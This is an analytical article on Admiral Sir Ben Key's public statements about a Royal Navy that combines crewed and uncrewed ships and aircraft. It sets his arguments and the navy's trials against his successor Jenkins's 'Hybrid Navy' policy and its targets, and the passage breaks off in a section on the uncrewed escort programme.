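# Admiral Sir Ben Key on a Royal Navy of crewed and uncrewed ships and aircraft

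## What kind of fleet did Ben Key describe?

Admiral Sir Ben Key was First Sea Lord, the professional head of the Royal Navy, from November 2021 to May 2025. He told shipbuilders, foreign naval chiefs and research institutes that the British fleet would come to combine crewed and uncrewed ships and aircraft. He made the point in a sentence or two at a time, usually during a speech about Russia, shipbuilding or recruitment. His wording and the range of craft he had in mind changed from one occasion to the next, so the date of each statement matters.

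Key joined the navy in 1984 as a university cadet and took a physics degree in London. CSIS's *UK's First Sea Lord on the Royal Navy* (2023), the transcript of an interview at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, lists much of his later career. He qualified as helicopter aircrew and as a principal warfare officer, then commanded the minehunter Sandown, the frigates Iron Duke and Lancaster, and the carrier Illustrious. He later became Fleet Commander and then Chief of Joint Operations, in charge of British military operations around the world. When he talked about uncrewed craft, he drew most readily on minehunting and naval flying, both of which he knew at first hand.

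The First Sea Lord commands the navy, advises ministers and answers for its fighting ability, but he does not control its funding. In May 2024, for instance, the Defence Secretary, Grant Shapps, announced up to six new amphibious ships, and Key then talked about how many sailors they would need. So when Key said "we will", he was describing the navy's plans, not necessarily anything the government had agreed to buy.

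Key's existing fleet was overwhelmingly crewed. When the host of a podcast, Hoover Institution's *Full Steam Ahead With The First Sea Lord* (2023), asked him for a beginner's guide to it, he listed four submarines carrying Trident nuclear missiles, seven other nuclear-powered submarines, two aircraft carriers, the destroyers and frigates that act as escorts, some smaller patrol vessels and the Royal Marines. He put the total at about 36,000 people, including reserves and civil servants. He mentioned no uncrewed craft, although the navy had plenty of small ones. Naval News' *Aircraft Carriers underpin Royal Navy plans to use UAS* put the inventory in May 2024 at around 300 uncrewed systems, about 40 of them aircraft.

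### Uncrewed, remotely piloted, autonomous

These words overlap in meaning, and people, including Key, do not always distinguish between them. An "uncrewed" ship or aircraft has nobody aboard, but someone may still be steering it remotely.

Seth Jones, who interviewed Key in Washington in October 2023, contrasted remotely piloted aircraft with autonomous ones. The MQ-9, a large American drone, is remotely piloted because a person normally flies it with a joystick from somewhere else. Jones had visited a US manufacturer whose aircraft could take off from a carrier, collect information and return without anyone necessarily touching a joystick. An autonomous machine like this carries out some or all of a task without a person controlling each step. Autonomy can be partial, as when a craft follows its own search pattern while a person decides where to send it and what to do about anything it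 finds.

Key also wanted automation aboard crewed ships, which is easy to mistake for a promise of uncrewed ones. A frigate with automated machinery can sail with fewer sailors, but it still has a crew.

### From one flight deck to a navy of "systems"

Key first described the future fleet on 10 February 2022, twelve weeks into the job, in the hall at Rosyth in Scotland where the first Type 31 frigate was being built. In *Admiral Sir Ben Key's speech to industry leaders in Rosyth*, Key (2022) looked ahead to 2035 and said the navy would "blend crewed and uncrewed systems", with drones flying from the same deck as F-35s, the piloted fighters that the two British carriers exist to operate.

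That was one sentence in a twenty-minute speech. Nearly everything else Key listed was crewed: Type 26 frigates to replace the ageing Type 23s, the Type 31s, the remaining Astute-class attack submarines and the new Dreadnought-class boats for the nuclear deterrent. He said the navy must be willing to dispose of old equipment earlier, to free money and room for new technology. He did not say which equipment, or how much of the replacement would be uncrewed. He conceded that much of the change would come after his time.

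Key had chosen the date because it was the anniversary of the launch of HMS Dreadnought in 1906, the ship that he said committed the navy to steam. This is loose history, since British battleships had given up sails well before then, and Dreadnought's real novelties were her turbines and her uniform battery of heavy guns. He returned to the comparison in another interview early that year, CSIS's *The Future of the Royal Navy*, when asked directly about autonomy. There he went beyond aircraft, describing autonomous underwater vehicles searching and clearing minefields, and machines keeping long watch ahead of a fleet. But he called autonomy "merely part of the fabric of what we require".

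Key next spoke at the Sea Power Conference, the navy's annual gathering of officers, officials, academics and industry. The International Institute for Strategic Studies hosted it in London in May 2022, about ten weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In *First Sea Lord's speech at Sea Power Conference*, Key (2022) said the navy needed to be modular, autonomous and agile. This is a thin description of a fleet, since he did not explain what an autonomous navy would consist of. By "autonomous" he seems to have meant an attitude to technology as much as any set of craft. "Modular" is clearer, because a year later he predicted that the hull might be one of the few parts of a ship to stay the same through its life, with everything fitted to it changing as technology advanced.

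Two details in the 2022 speech were more concrete. Key said that HMS Prince of Wales, the second of the carriers, had already tried out jet drones while her sister ship flew F-35s. He also described a visit the month before to StormCloud, a navy technology effort working with companies such as Amazon Web Services, Anduril and Microsoft. He listed weaponised "UxVs" among the things he had seen there, a term for uncrewed vehicles in which the "x" can stand for air, surface or underwater. Armed uncrewed craft were therefore in his speeches from the first year. In its own news report of the conference, the Royal Navy (2022) more cautiously described embracing technology to "futureproof" the service.

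### The May 2023 speech was about aircraft

Key was most specific at the following year's conference, which a different institute, the Council on Geostrategy, ran at Lancaster House on 16 and 17 May (*First Sea Lord's Sea Power Conference 2023*, 2023). In his *Sea Power Conference keynote speech*, he said that both the escorts and the carriers would in future "operate a mix of crewed and uncrewed aircraft", and then named the aircraft in two stages.

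Uncrewed helicopters that can stay airborne for long periods would come first, along with jet-powered Banshee drones. The helicopters are the part that matters for escorts, because a frigate has a small flight deck and normally carries a crewed helicopter. Naval News reported that Peregrine, the navy's first uncrewed helicopter, was meant to give a deployed frigate round-the-clock surveillance and add to what the ship's crewed Wildcat could do.

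After that, Key wanted larger aircraft with long range and endurance, some for surveillance and some for "offensive strike". They would take off from and land on the carriers. This is demanding for a heavy drone because the two British carriers have a ramp at the bow but lack the catapults and arrester wires that American carriers use to launch and stop aircraft. Key called this a vision for the near term but gave no year.

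Key was talking about what would fly from crewed ships, both escorts and carriers. He did not propose an uncrewed frigate or destroyer anywhere in the May 2023 speech, even when he answered critics who wanted more mass, meaning more ships and weapons, and would accept less sophisticated ones to get it. His answer was the Type 31, a cheaper crewed frigate that the navy could build in greater numbers and spread around the world. He mentioned uncrewed craft as something for that ship to carry.

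### The widest version

A few months later, in the Gallipoli Memorial Lecture at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence research institute, Key no longer limited this to aircraft. RUSI's *Admiral Sir Ben Key on the Utility of Maritime Power* shows that the lecture was separate from the Sea Power Conference. Key said the Nord Stream pipeline explosions had happened a year earlier, so the lecture was in about September 2023.

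Key (2023), in *RUSI Gallipoli Lecture 2023*, said that over the next decade the navy would become a data-driven force using artificial intelligence, with "a combination of crewed, autonomous and remotely piloted systems". This is his broadest description, because "systems" covers anything from aircraft to submersibles and because he distinguished autonomous craft from remotely piloted ones, which he had earlier grouped together as uncrewed. He also gave an undersea example: RFA Proteus, a crewed support ship bought second-hand from the commercial market, would use autonomous vehicles and submersibles to help protect seabed pipelines and cables.

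But Key did not say how much of this combined fleet would be uncrewed. The same sentence began with the 16 ships and six submarines that the navy had on order or in build, all conventional crewed vessels, and he gave no figure for uncrewed vessels or aircraft. His description would fit a fleet with a few dozen drones aboard its frigates or one in which most ships were uncrewed. Nothing else he said that autumn suggests the latter. In the Washington interview that October, he told CSIS that the new technology was "complementary stuff" and added, "This isn't replacement."

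### 2024: smaller crews and an empty cockpit

The Council on Geostrategy hosted the Sea Power Conference again on 14 and 15 May 2024. Key did not give a keynote this time. The programme, Council on Geostrategy's *First Sea Lord's Sea Power Conference 2024* (2024), lists him as welcoming the guests, talking on stage with the historian Dan Snow and closing the event. His most considered words are in his signed foreword to the proceedings, published that year under the same title. He wrote that the navy had the chance to complete a transformation as significant as the one from sail to steam, or coal to oil, and that "2040 is our headmark". A headmark is the fixed point a ship steers towards.

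This is the grandest claim of the series and the least informative about the fleet. In the foreword, Key wrote about technological advantage in general and the rebuilding of the navy then under way. He did not mention uncrewed craft, let alone promise a largely uncrewed navy by 2040. The year 2040 was the theme of the whole conference, and it does not replace his earlier dates. At Rosyth he was looking ahead to 2035, and in the Gallipoli lecture he gave "the next decade" as the period for a mixed force.

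Key's spoken remarks at the conference were more concrete and concerned crewed ships. Bishop (2024), in *Royal Navy crews of future warships could be reduced by three-quarters*, reported that he expected the new amphibious vessels, the multi-role support ships, to sail with about 100 people, where HMS Albion and HMS Bulwark needed around 400. A senior navy source told Bishop that 120 to 130 was likelier and that a ship's company would struggle below that. Key put the "sweet spot" for a crew at between 30 and 250. Even the low end of that range means a crewed ship, consistent with the "lean crewing and relentless automation" he had already promised in the Gallipoli lecture.

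By December 2024 Key had gone well beyond his other statements, saying that the navy's "working assumption" was that the future air wing of its two carriers (all the aircraft they embark) would be "entirely uncrewed". Wall reported the remark in *Royal Navy Chief Sees Future Carrier Air Wings As Uncrewed*, for the trade publication Aviation Week. It is hard to reconcile with the picture of drones beside jets from Rosyth or, in the case of the jets' pilots, with "this isn't replacement".

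Key was most likely describing different moments. Commodore Steve Bolton, who was responsible for shaping the navy's future aviation requirements, told a conference in May 2024 that uncrewed aircraft would at first add to the crewed ones. A phased transition would follow, paced by what the aircraft proved able to do rather than by a timetable, Naval News reported. On that account, the mixed deck is a stage towards an uncrewed air wing. Planners can also drop a working assumption, which does not commit the navy to retiring anything. The carriers would still have crews, so even Key's boldest sentence describes a mixed fleet, with uncrewed aircraft flying from crewed ships.

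Key might have cleared this up at the 2025 Sea Power Conference, which the Council on Geostrategy was due to host for a third year on 12 and 13 May. The navy postponed it when he stepped back from his duties, according to the notice in the Council's *First Sea Lord's Sea Power Conference 2025* (2025).

### Did he call it "hybrid"?

Key did not call the fleet "hybrid" in any of these speeches or in the 2024 foreword. He described its make-up as a "blend" in 2022, and as a "mix" and a "combination" in 2023. He did use "hybrid" in the October 2023 interview with CSIS, but he was talking about Russia and deniable kinds of attack that stop short of open war.

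"Hybrid fleet" is still a fair general label for what Key described, as long as it isn't taken as his own wording. The capitalised "Hybrid Navy" is a later policy of his successor, General Sir Gwyn Jenkins. Jenkins (2025), in *First Sea Lord General Sir Gwyn Jenkins speech at DSEI 2025*, told a London arms fair that September that the service would become "a new hybrid Navy".

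## Why did he want uncrewed systems, and what did he think they could not do?

People who favour a mixed fleet usually say that uncrewed craft keep sailors out of danger, enter service faster than warships, add numbers and save money. Key made a full argument for safety. He said a lot about speed, though most of it would apply to any new equipment. He looked mainly to allies and a cheaper crewed frigate for numbers, and he did not claim that drones save money. He talked far more about finding enough sailors, which explains much of his interest in automation.

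### Minefields and long watches

Key made his best argument in an early 2022 interview with CSIS, when he asked why the navy would put people into a minefield if an autonomous underwater vehicle could find and clear the mines. The crew of a traditional minehunter, such as the one he had commanded, has to work in or close to the mined water. By 2023 he thought autonomous minehunting systems had proved his point, as he told Church in *We are effectively in a war for talent in this country*, an interview for The House magazine.

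The argument is strong for minehunting because the danger comes from being in the minefield, so keeping the crew out removes most of it. The work is also slow and repetitive, and a machine that operates cautiously can still do it usefully.

Uncrewed systems have a limit even in mine clearance, as Key's account of the Black Sea illustrates. In his 2023 Gallipoli lecture, *The Utility of Maritime Power in Global Security*, he said that the Royal Navy was helping Ukraine build up its mine clearance, but that the main work could not start until it was safe enough. Although an uncrewed vehicle protects its operators from the mines, an enemy who is still shooting can attack the rest of the operation.

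The argument for keeping sailors out of minefields applies less well to most other naval work. A frigate escorting merchant ships faces an enemy who reacts to it, and its crew does dozens of jobs, including repairing the ship when something hits it. Key never argued that the same reasoning would let a frigate sail without a crew, but he did apply a weaker version to crewed ships in May 2024, when Bishop quoted him asking, "Why would you put into harm's way more people than you need to?" Everyone agrees that sailors shouldn't be sent to sea unnecessarily, but his question doesn't help settle the disagreement over how many a warship needs.

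In the 2022 interview he also said that keeping a long surveillance watch ahead of a fleet was a "really dull" job and a poor use of human instincts and skills. He wanted machines to gather the information so that commanders at sea could make better decisions quickly. This argument applies to much more of a navy's daily work than his argument about minefields.

But machines that watch all day also produce a great deal of data for somebody to look at. According to a panel summary in the Council on Geostrategy's *First Sea Lord's Sea Power Conference 2024 Conference Proceedings* (2024), sailors would need training to fight with the ship and "not fight the data". Unless software sorts most of what the drones collect, sailors will still have to keep a dull watch, at a screen instead of on the bridge.

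### Trying things quickly

Key's first argument for speed was the threat from Britain's rivals. At Rosyth in February 2022, he said that the threat was setting the pace and that freely available technology had narrowed the gap between states and armed groups. In his May 2023 keynote, he cited an estimate that China had made half of the world's public investment in quantum technology in 2021.

Ukraine gave him a more direct example. In October 2023 he told CSIS that Ukrainian innovation was pushing Russian ships back in the Black Sea. He asked how the Royal Navy could achieve similar effects, and how it would defend itself if somebody used the same methods against it. UK Defence Journal reported that he pointed specifically to Ukraine's uncrewed and autonomous vessels when he talked to Dan Snow in May 2024.

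His remedy was mostly to change the navy's habits. At Rosyth he said he wanted it to bring some of the risk-taking it shows on operations into its business decisions. Three months later, after visiting StormCloud, Key said the navy could "pitch, produce and procure" much faster than before. In the October interview he described small entrepreneurial teams free to explore new technology, and another group working out how to bring the good ideas into service at scale. He wanted a "fail-fast mentality", which means testing an idea early and dropping it quickly if it doesn't work. He had been blunter in May, when he said that nobody could build a credible navy on "fluffy vision statements" and fairy dust.

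Key's argument is sensible, but it is about how to buy equipment. His main example in the May 2023 speech was a quantum accelerometer, which the navy was testing with Imperial College London aboard its trials ship, Patrick Blackett. The instrument measures a vessel's movement so that the vessel can navigate without satellites. It would be just as useful on a crewed frigate as on an uncrewed vessel.

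Key's argument about speed supports uncrewed craft only if a small drone is easier to test, alter and throw away than a warship meant to last for decades. He did not say this explicitly, but he probably believed it, since he expected most of a ship except the hull to change during its life.

He also did not address what happens if the navy retires old equipment early, as he wanted, and then abandons the new technology because it fails. The navy would have neither the old ship nor its replacement. Failing fast does little harm while the experiment is small and the old ship is still in service.

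Key showed his impatience with rules most clearly at CSIS in October 2023, when Seth Jones asked him about American controls on exporting military technology. He cited *The Rules of the Game*, a history of the Royal Navy between Trafalgar and Jutland that British staff officers know well. As he summarised it, the "regulators" rise to the top in a long peace, and the "rat catchers" do in war. Nelson made his intentions clear beforehand and let his captains decide how to carry them out. At Jutland in 1916 the fleet depended on flag signals, which smoke obscured.

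Key wanted more "rat catchers", people who act on their own initiative, so that allies could share information with fewer hurdles. That is reasonable for information sharing, but a navy's regulators also include the people who check that a weapon is safe to use, and Key did not say which rules he would keep.

### Numbers came from allies and a crewed frigate

Supporters of uncrewed fleets now base much of their case on mass, which depends on both how many craft a navy has and how many it can accept losing. In *First Sea Lord speech at RUSI*, Jenkins (2026) listed mass among the things his Hybrid Navy would provide. Key had several chances to make this argument but mostly gave other answers.

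At Rosyth he said Britain would respond to Russia and China by relying on allies, combining the latest technology and thinking differently, rather than by matching them "hull for hull" or person for person. Five months later, Key (2022), in *First Sea Lord's speech to the Council on Geostrategy*, described China as building perhaps the largest navy in the world by number of hulls, alongside a huge coastguard and maritime militia. This time his only answer was alliances, and he said that states that don't build them ultimately fail. He mentioned automation only as one of the ways the navy had freed people for the front line.

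In May 2023, Key told critics who wanted more mass that he would welcome more ships, but not if the navy lost the ability to do its hardest jobs. He gave the example of hunting Russia's newest submarines, which are among the quietest in the world. He told the conference that he did not see coming second in that contest "as a desirable option".

Key was right that ten ships that can't hear a submarine are no substitute for one that can. But he treated numbers and quality as alternatives, and they needn't be. Many cheap uncrewed sensors might help a few very good frigates find the submarine, which is roughly the idea behind Atlantic Bastion, the detection network the navy later planned for the North Atlantic. Key instead relied on the crewed Type 31 frigate to add numbers.

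MPs pressed him on ship numbers that November, in the hearing published as the House of Commons Defence Committee's *Armed Forces Readiness* (2023). Key agreed that Britain could do with a bigger navy and said there would always be more tasks than ships. Mark Francois, a Conservative member, then asked how many of the 17 frigates and destroyers could fight that night. He had to ask several times before Key said that fewer than ten were at very high readiness and that the navy kept about half the fleet at high readiness or above. Key insisted that he could still meet every task the defence plan set for those ships, but accepted that the navy was carrying more risk than a couple of years earlier.

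Key made surprisingly little of uncrewed ships as a source of numbers, given how thin the escort force was. He came closest in Washington a month before the hearing, when he said uncrewed systems let a navy "multiply the effects" it has. A frigate with several drones can watch more sea than one without, but it can still be in only one ocean at a time, and the drones may have nowhere to land if it sinks. Key also did not argue in these speeches that uncrewed craft are useful because a navy can accept losing them, although the ability to absorb losses is half of what mass means.

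### Saving sailors, not money

The evidence that Key wanted uncrewed systems to save money is even weaker. At Rosyth, he quoted his predecessor, Admiral Sir Tony Radakin, as saying that the way to make the navy more lethal was "not more people or more cash". Key proposed better skills and new methods instead. He was promising to get more from the same budget, and his plan to retire equipment early would move money within it. The only vessel he recommended for its lower price was the Type 31.

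Key did not say in any of these speeches or interviews that an uncrewed craft would do a job more cheaply than a crewed one. The Ministry of Defence came closer to saying so in 2026, when it said that new drone-controlling warships would extend the navy's reach "without a proportional increase in crew or cost", according to UK Defence Journal's *UK to buy drone command warships instead of new destroyers*.

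Key promised "lean crewing" in a passage of the Gallipoli lecture about how the navy recruits, employs and keeps people, and how it looks after their families, so the phrase seems to be about staffing more than cutting costs. The government had told the navy to grow, yet its full-time trained strength fell by 0.6 per cent in the year to October 2022, as Church reported. If each ship needs fewer sailors, the same workforce can crew more ships.

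In May 2024 Key said that smaller crews could give up menial jobs such as painting the ship, so the navy could concentrate on recruiting specialists. The widely repeated figure of 100 people for the new amphibious ships needs some caution, because Allison, in *Future Royal Navy ships to need less crew*, reported from the same conference that Key "was very clear" he had no specific numbers in mind. In Bishop's direct quotations, Key says only that the crew would be much smaller than on the existing ships.

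Key told Church it was "inevitable" that AI would take jobs in the navy, while the sailors who ran the AI systems would be "doing something different". Technical specialists are the people private companies most want to hire, so the navy could replace a shortage of general sailors with a shortage of engineers, a risk Key did not discuss.

### Why he did not expect a robot war

Key wanted more uncrewed systems at sea but did not think they could take over war from people. He gave the same interviewer his reason twice. In early 2022 he said that war is ultimately between humans. If two countries sent uncrewed ships to fight each other and one side's ships won, he said, the people who had the quarrel would all still be alive "somewhere else", with the same interests, and would still have to resolve their differences.

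In October 2023 he added that conflict ends in people's minds, and that ending it very often requires people to be physically involved, "because otherwise the jeopardy just isn't there". He therefore cautioned against expecting a "robot war" any time soon. He allowed that one might come in many decades, but compared anyone who could forecast that far ahead to an astrologer. He also wondered whether he was "a bit of a Luddite".

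His argument about politics is convincing, because sinking a machine doesn't change what a government wants. Ukraine used uncrewed boats, along with missiles, to drive much of Russia's Black Sea Fleet away from the Ukrainian coast, but the war continued.

The part about danger is weaker, because people can be in danger without being aboard the ships. In the same October interview, Key said that a successful blockade can strangle a country's economy. If uncrewed vessels enforced the blockade, or if a country lost the uncrewed fleet that had kept its ports open, its people would soon feel the danger. A battle between machines could therefore help to settle a war by determining who gets food and fuel.

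The minefield argument is also in some tension with Key's view of how wars end. He wanted to take sailors out of danger wherever a machine could do the work, yet he thought human danger was part of what brings wars to an end. The two views are compatible if he was only predicting that people would go on fighting in person, and he probably was. He wasn't recommending that the navy keep sailors at risk for the sake of it. But a prediction that some people will be at risk somewhere doesn't settle how many of them should be aboard frigates. It is consistent with a navy of 50 crewed ships or one of five crewed ships and hundreds of drones.

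To show how many crewed ships a navy needs, Key would have had to name the jobs that machines do badly and count the ships needed for them. Jenkins offered evidence closer to this in 2026. He said a series of war games had consistently shown that crewed warships were needed alongside uncrewed systems, though the warships' role in command and coordination would change, UK Defence Journal reported.

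Key said the new technology would complement people rather than replace them. As a claim about war in general, this follows from his argument, but it oversimplifies what happens in particular jobs. An autonomous minehunter does replace people in the minefield, and his later working assumption about the carriers would mean replacing pilots. Still, his default was a crewed navy helped by machines. Under Jenkins, the default became "uncrewed wherever possible; crewed only where necessary" (Royal Navy, 2025).

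### AI and the decision to fire

Key made his fullest public statement on artificial intelligence in a short passage of the May 2023 keynote. He said that friends and potential adversaries were adopting AI, and that it was making navies "reimagine warfare". His goal was "enhanced lethality and survivability", meaning a force better at destroying its enemies and harder to destroy. He wanted AI in everything the navy did, from office work to combat, and above all in how it gathers, processes, moves and stores data. He gave no example of an AI system that would make a ship more lethal, and did not say how the navy would measure the improvement.

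He was more specific with Church, saying that most people at sea are predictable, so software with enough data about normal traffic can pick out a vessel that behaves oddly. The crew might be smuggling drugs, fishing illegally or surveying the seabed near a cable. This is a good use for AI because the software flags a ship and a person then decides whether it deserves a closer look, so a mistake at this stage needn't hurt anyone.

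Weapons are harder, because a mistake can kill somebody before anyone can correct it. Key told CSIS in October 2023 that, for all the AI available, "judgments about do we or do we not" would still take place in the human mind. He mentioned *Eye in the Sky*, a film in which officers and ministers argue over a drone strike that may kill a child. Speaking ten days after the Hamas attacks on Israel, he also said that technology alone would not solve the problem of an enemy hiding among civilians and hostages.

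These are good examples of why a clear picture does not make a decision easy, but they don't settle how much a machine may decide. In the film, people control the aircraft remotely and a person fires the missile, so the question of autonomous weapons hardly arises. A commander could approve every shot individually, or could order an armed underwater craft to attack any submarine it finds in a certain area during the next six hours. A person has made a judgement in both cases, but the machine has far more freedom in the second. Warships already carry close-range guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles, because a person may be too slow.

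Key did not say where he would draw this line. He had mentioned weaponised uncrewed vehicles in 2022 and "offensive strike" drones in 2023 without saying who or what would authorise an attack. He also did not explain how the navy would catch an AI system's errors once the system was in service. Failing fast, a way to run trials, is a poor way to find out that a weapon picks the wrong targets. Church reported that Key could not comment on the tangible risks of AI aboard ships.

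In June 2022, seven months into Key's tenure, the Ministry of Defence published a policy paper called *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*. It sets a general rule that weapons that identify, select and attack targets must have "context-appropriate human involvement", which can mean a person supervising in real time or setting the weapon's limits in advance.

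## What did the navy do about it, under Key and after him?

Under Key the navy acquired three ships of commercial design to work with uncrewed craft, tried several drones on a carrier and made some progress towards hunting mines without crewed minehunters. It committed far more money to crewed warships. In November 2022 the government ordered five more Type 26 frigates for £4.2 billion, while the two larger support ships, Proteus and Stirling Castle, together cost a little over £100 million. Uncrewed equipment is supposed to be cheaper, so the gap in spending exaggerates the difference in priority, but the navy was still mainly a crewed one.

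### Trials and regular service under Key

The navy unveiled its experimental ship, Patrick Blackett, in July 2022. She is about 42 metres long and has a small crew, an open deck for containers of equipment, and a design normally used to ferry workers to offshore platforms. Her purpose was to let engineers run tests at sea without waiting for a frigate to become available. The quantum accelerometer that Key praised in 2023 went to sea aboard her, and later that year she joined an exercise with uncrewed craft off Portugal.

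The navy's experimentation ship has arguably been more useful since Key left. *UK launches strike drone from experimentation ship at sea* (Bahtić, 2026) reported in early July that the navy had launched a strike drone from her off the south coast of England. By mid-October the navy was launching the same type, the British-made Nyan, from HMS Queen Elizabeth in the North Atlantic (Royal Navy, *Strike drones launched from British aircraft carrier for the first time*, 2026). The drone went from trials ship to carrier in a few months, which is close to the pace Key had asked for.

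The carrier trials began before Key took over, when HMS Prince of Wales launched Banshee jet drones in September 2021 under Admiral Radakin, then First Sea Lord. A Banshee takes off from a catapult on a trailer and comes down by parachute, so the trial showed that a carrier could launch a small jet drone but not that one could land back aboard.

Two trials on the same ship in 2023 did include landings. In September a twin-engined cargo drone flew out to her from Cornwall, landed, and flew back. In November, off the American east coast, she launched and recovered Mojave, a much larger propeller-driven aircraft made by General Atomics. Mojave needed neither a catapult nor arrester wires. The need for that equipment had been the difficulty with the heavy drones Key called for that May. No order for Mojave followed while he was in office. *Plans To Fly Talon Blue CCA Drone From British Carrier*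 (Trevithick, 2026) describes propeller-driven types as still the only drones to have both taken off from and landed on the British carriers three years later. So the navy had not yet landed a jet drone on a ship when Key spoke in December 2024 of an entirely uncrewed air wing.

Less equipment had reached regular service. Peregrine, the uncrewed helicopter, was flying from the frigate HMS Lancaster in the Gulf in the first half of 2025. Proteus entered service in October 2023, nine months after the navy bought her, and in November 2024 she helped watch the Russian spy ship Yantar near British seabed cables. That was a real operation, though a crewed vessel can shadow a ship without drones.

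Stirling Castle did worse. The navy bought her in early 2023 for about £40 million as a mother ship for uncrewed minehunting. Her sailors were to come from the Royal Fleet Auxiliary, the civilian-crewed service that supports the fleet. But the service was badly short of people, and she lay idle for much of 2024. The navy eventually took her over and crewed her itself, and she is now HMS Stirling Castle. Her case is awkward for anyone who hoped uncrewed systems would relieve a shortage of sailors, because the uncrewed boats still needed a crewed mother ship.

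### Minehunting with and without a minehunter

A traditional minehunter has a plastic hull and quiet machinery, because many mines react to a ship's magnetism or noise. She moves slowly through the suspect area while her sonar searches the seabed ahead. Operators decide whether each echo looks like a mine or a rock. The ship then stops some distance away and sends a diver or a small remotely piloted vehicle to look more closely and, if the object is a mine, destroy it with an explosive charge. Throughout, the whole crew of around 40 is in or beside the water they are clearing.

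With the newer method, the mother ship stays outside the suspect area and lowers an uncrewed boat about 11 metres long. The boat tows a sonar to record the seabed, or an autonomous underwater vehicle records it by travelling back and forth in parallel lines. Operators study the images in a cabin on the mother ship or ashore, then send a remotely piloted vehicle to destroy any mines they find. Another boat can tow equipment that imitates a ship's magnetism and noise to set off mines.

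If everything works, nobody has to enter the minefield. The total number of people at sea may not fall, though, because the mother ship carries its own crew as well as the operators. It usually has an ordinary steel hull, so it can't safely follow a boat that breaks down among the mines. Much of the autonomy is in the searching, which is the slow part, and a person still decides which objects to blow up.

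The move to uncrewed minehunting was well under way by May 2025 but not finished. The navy had retired nearly all of its Sandown-class minehunters, but it still had the older Hunt class and kept crewed minehunters in the Gulf. Uncrewed boats and underwater vehicles were already working there and in British waters. The first of four larger minehunting systems, from a joint programme with France, had arrived only a few months earlier. Key's claim in 2023 that autonomous minehunting had been proven was fair for the technique, but the navy still needed the old ships.

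A harder test came in 2026, after Iran shut the Strait of Hormuz. In *First Sea Lord speech at RUSI*, Jenkins said the navy had spent several weeks turning RFA Lyme Bay, a landing ship, into a mother ship for uncrewed minehunting. One advantage of this method is that the navy can move the equipment to whatever suitable ship is available, but the conversion also shows that it had no mother ship ready. Jenkins said such capabilities would protect British interests "at a fraction of the cost of a multi-million-pound missile". A conventional minehunter would have been a fairer comparison, since missiles of that kind aren't used to clear mines, but he said only in general terms that the method cost less than traditional ships.

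### What went into the Strategic Defence Review

The government published the Strategic Defence Review on 2 June 2025, a few days after Jenkins took over. It had launched the review in July 2024 under three outside reviewers, Lord Robertson, General Sir Richard Barrons and Fiona Hill. Key led the navy for about ten of the eleven months they worked on it. They wanted a cheaper and simpler fleet that combined advanced warships with less complex craft, and carriers that operated drones and long-range missiles as well as piloted jets. The published Review included the phrase "New Hybrid Navy".

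It is hard to establish how much of this was Key's work, because the recommendations are the reviewers' and do not name the officers who proposed them. The clearest sign of work done in his time is the plan for hunting submarines. By spring 2025 navy planners were talking to industry about Project Cabot, a scheme for watching the North Atlantic with uncrewed sensors. In its first phase, Atlantic Net, companies would own and run the equipment and supply the navy with what it detected. Planning like that takes longer than the few weeks between Key's departure and the Review. The Ministry of Defence signed up a company for Atlantic Net in November 2026.

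So the Hybrid Navy has roots in Key's tenure, and probably in his staff's contributions to the Review. But that doesn't make the later policy his, because he had said nothing in public about its most distinctive promise, uncrewed warships sailing as escorts.

### From a "mix" to a rule

Key did not specify the proportions of his "mix" of crewed and uncrewed ships and aircraft. In September 2025 Jenkins announced a rule, "uncrewed wherever possible; crewed only where necessary", under which anyone who wants sailors aboard a new vessel has to explain why. The rule is still open to argument, because Jenkins did not say who decides what is possible, or whether an uncrewed craft that can do most of a frigate's job is good enough.

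He gave the example of a Type 26 frigate going into the North Atlantic with two uncrewed escorts, which would use AI to work with the frigate and carry extra sensors, weapons and decoys. Two of the three ships would have no crew, whereas Key's drones would have flown from a crewed frigate.

Jenkins also gave a different reason for using uncrewed escorts. He argued that they would be simple enough to build at scale and so "put mass to sea", whereas Key had looked to allies and the Type 31 for numbers. By April 2026 Jenkins had added that the cost of each unit must come down, since the navy would never have unlimited money.

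He also argued for making the fleet harder for an enemy to destroy. He pointed out that Ukraine, with no warships, had destroyed or disabled a third of Russia's Black Sea Fleet, mainly with maritime drones, uncrewed vessels and long-range strikes. If the navy spreads its sensors and missiles over several cheap hulls, an attacker has to find each one and use a weapon on it, and sinking any one of them achieves less. Key had mainly drawn a lesson about speed from the same war.

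Jenkins has not been entirely consistent about whether new systems will replace existing ones. In *First Sea Lord's speech delivered to the International Sea Power Conference 2025* (Jenkins, 2025), he said the navy would "discard the old and leap to the new" and had already moved on from its concepts for new landing ships in favour of smaller, more autonomous ones. Four months later he said the Hybrid Navy was "not about replacing existing capabilities". In June 2026 the government dropped the Type 83, the planned successor to its six Type 45 destroyers. According to Reuters' *UK Scraps Plans To Replace Destroyers With Focus On Drone Warships* (2026), it will instead buy at least six Common Combat Vessels to control uncrewed systems in the air, on the surface and underwater. The new vessels should arrive from the early 2030s, and the Type 45s are due to retire by the end of 2038.

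These statements are consistent if "existing capabilities" means ships already in the fleet, not ships the navy had only planned. The Common Combat Vessels will have crews. But a plan for conventional destroyers has been dropped, and Key never proposed dropping one.

### Jenkins's targets

Jenkins attached dates to his plans, which Key rarely did, so it is possible to check them.

| Target | When set | Originally due | Due date as of April 2026 | Position in early December 2026 |
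|---|---|---|---|---|
| First uncrewed escort sailing with a warship | September 2025 | By September 2027 | By April 2028 | None announced at sea; rules for such vessels unfinished |
| First jet-powered collaborative drone launched from a carrier | September 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | Not done; demonstration planned for 2027 |
| First Atlantic Bastion sensors in the water | September 2025 | 2026 | 2026 | Not publicly confirmed; first phase due to be usable in September 2027 |
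| Project Beehive's first 20 uncrewed boats | No target in the September 2025 speech | None given | Already delivered | Delivered; trials from warships under way |

Two of the dates moved between December 2025 and April 2026. In December Jenkins still promised a jet demonstrator "next year", meaning 2026, and repeated that the first escort would be in the water within two years of his September speech. In April he again promised the jet "next year", which by then meant 2027. He also said again that the escort would sail "within the next two years", which taken literally adds seven months. He may have reused the phrase without meaning to announce a delay, but he did not restate the September 2027 date.

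#### The escort

The escort looks the most doubtful of the four. Thomas (2026), in *Exposing the flaw in the UK’s Type 91 drone ships*, reported in July that the launch system needed for one of the planned uncrewed classes might not exist yet. A month later Thomas (2026), in *UK MUSV testbed timeline clashes with Type 9X introduction*, reported that the dates for an uncrewed test vessel overlap with the introduction of the Type 9X family, the uncrewed ships it ought to inform. Its lessons could therefore arrive after the designs are settled, which would limit their use.

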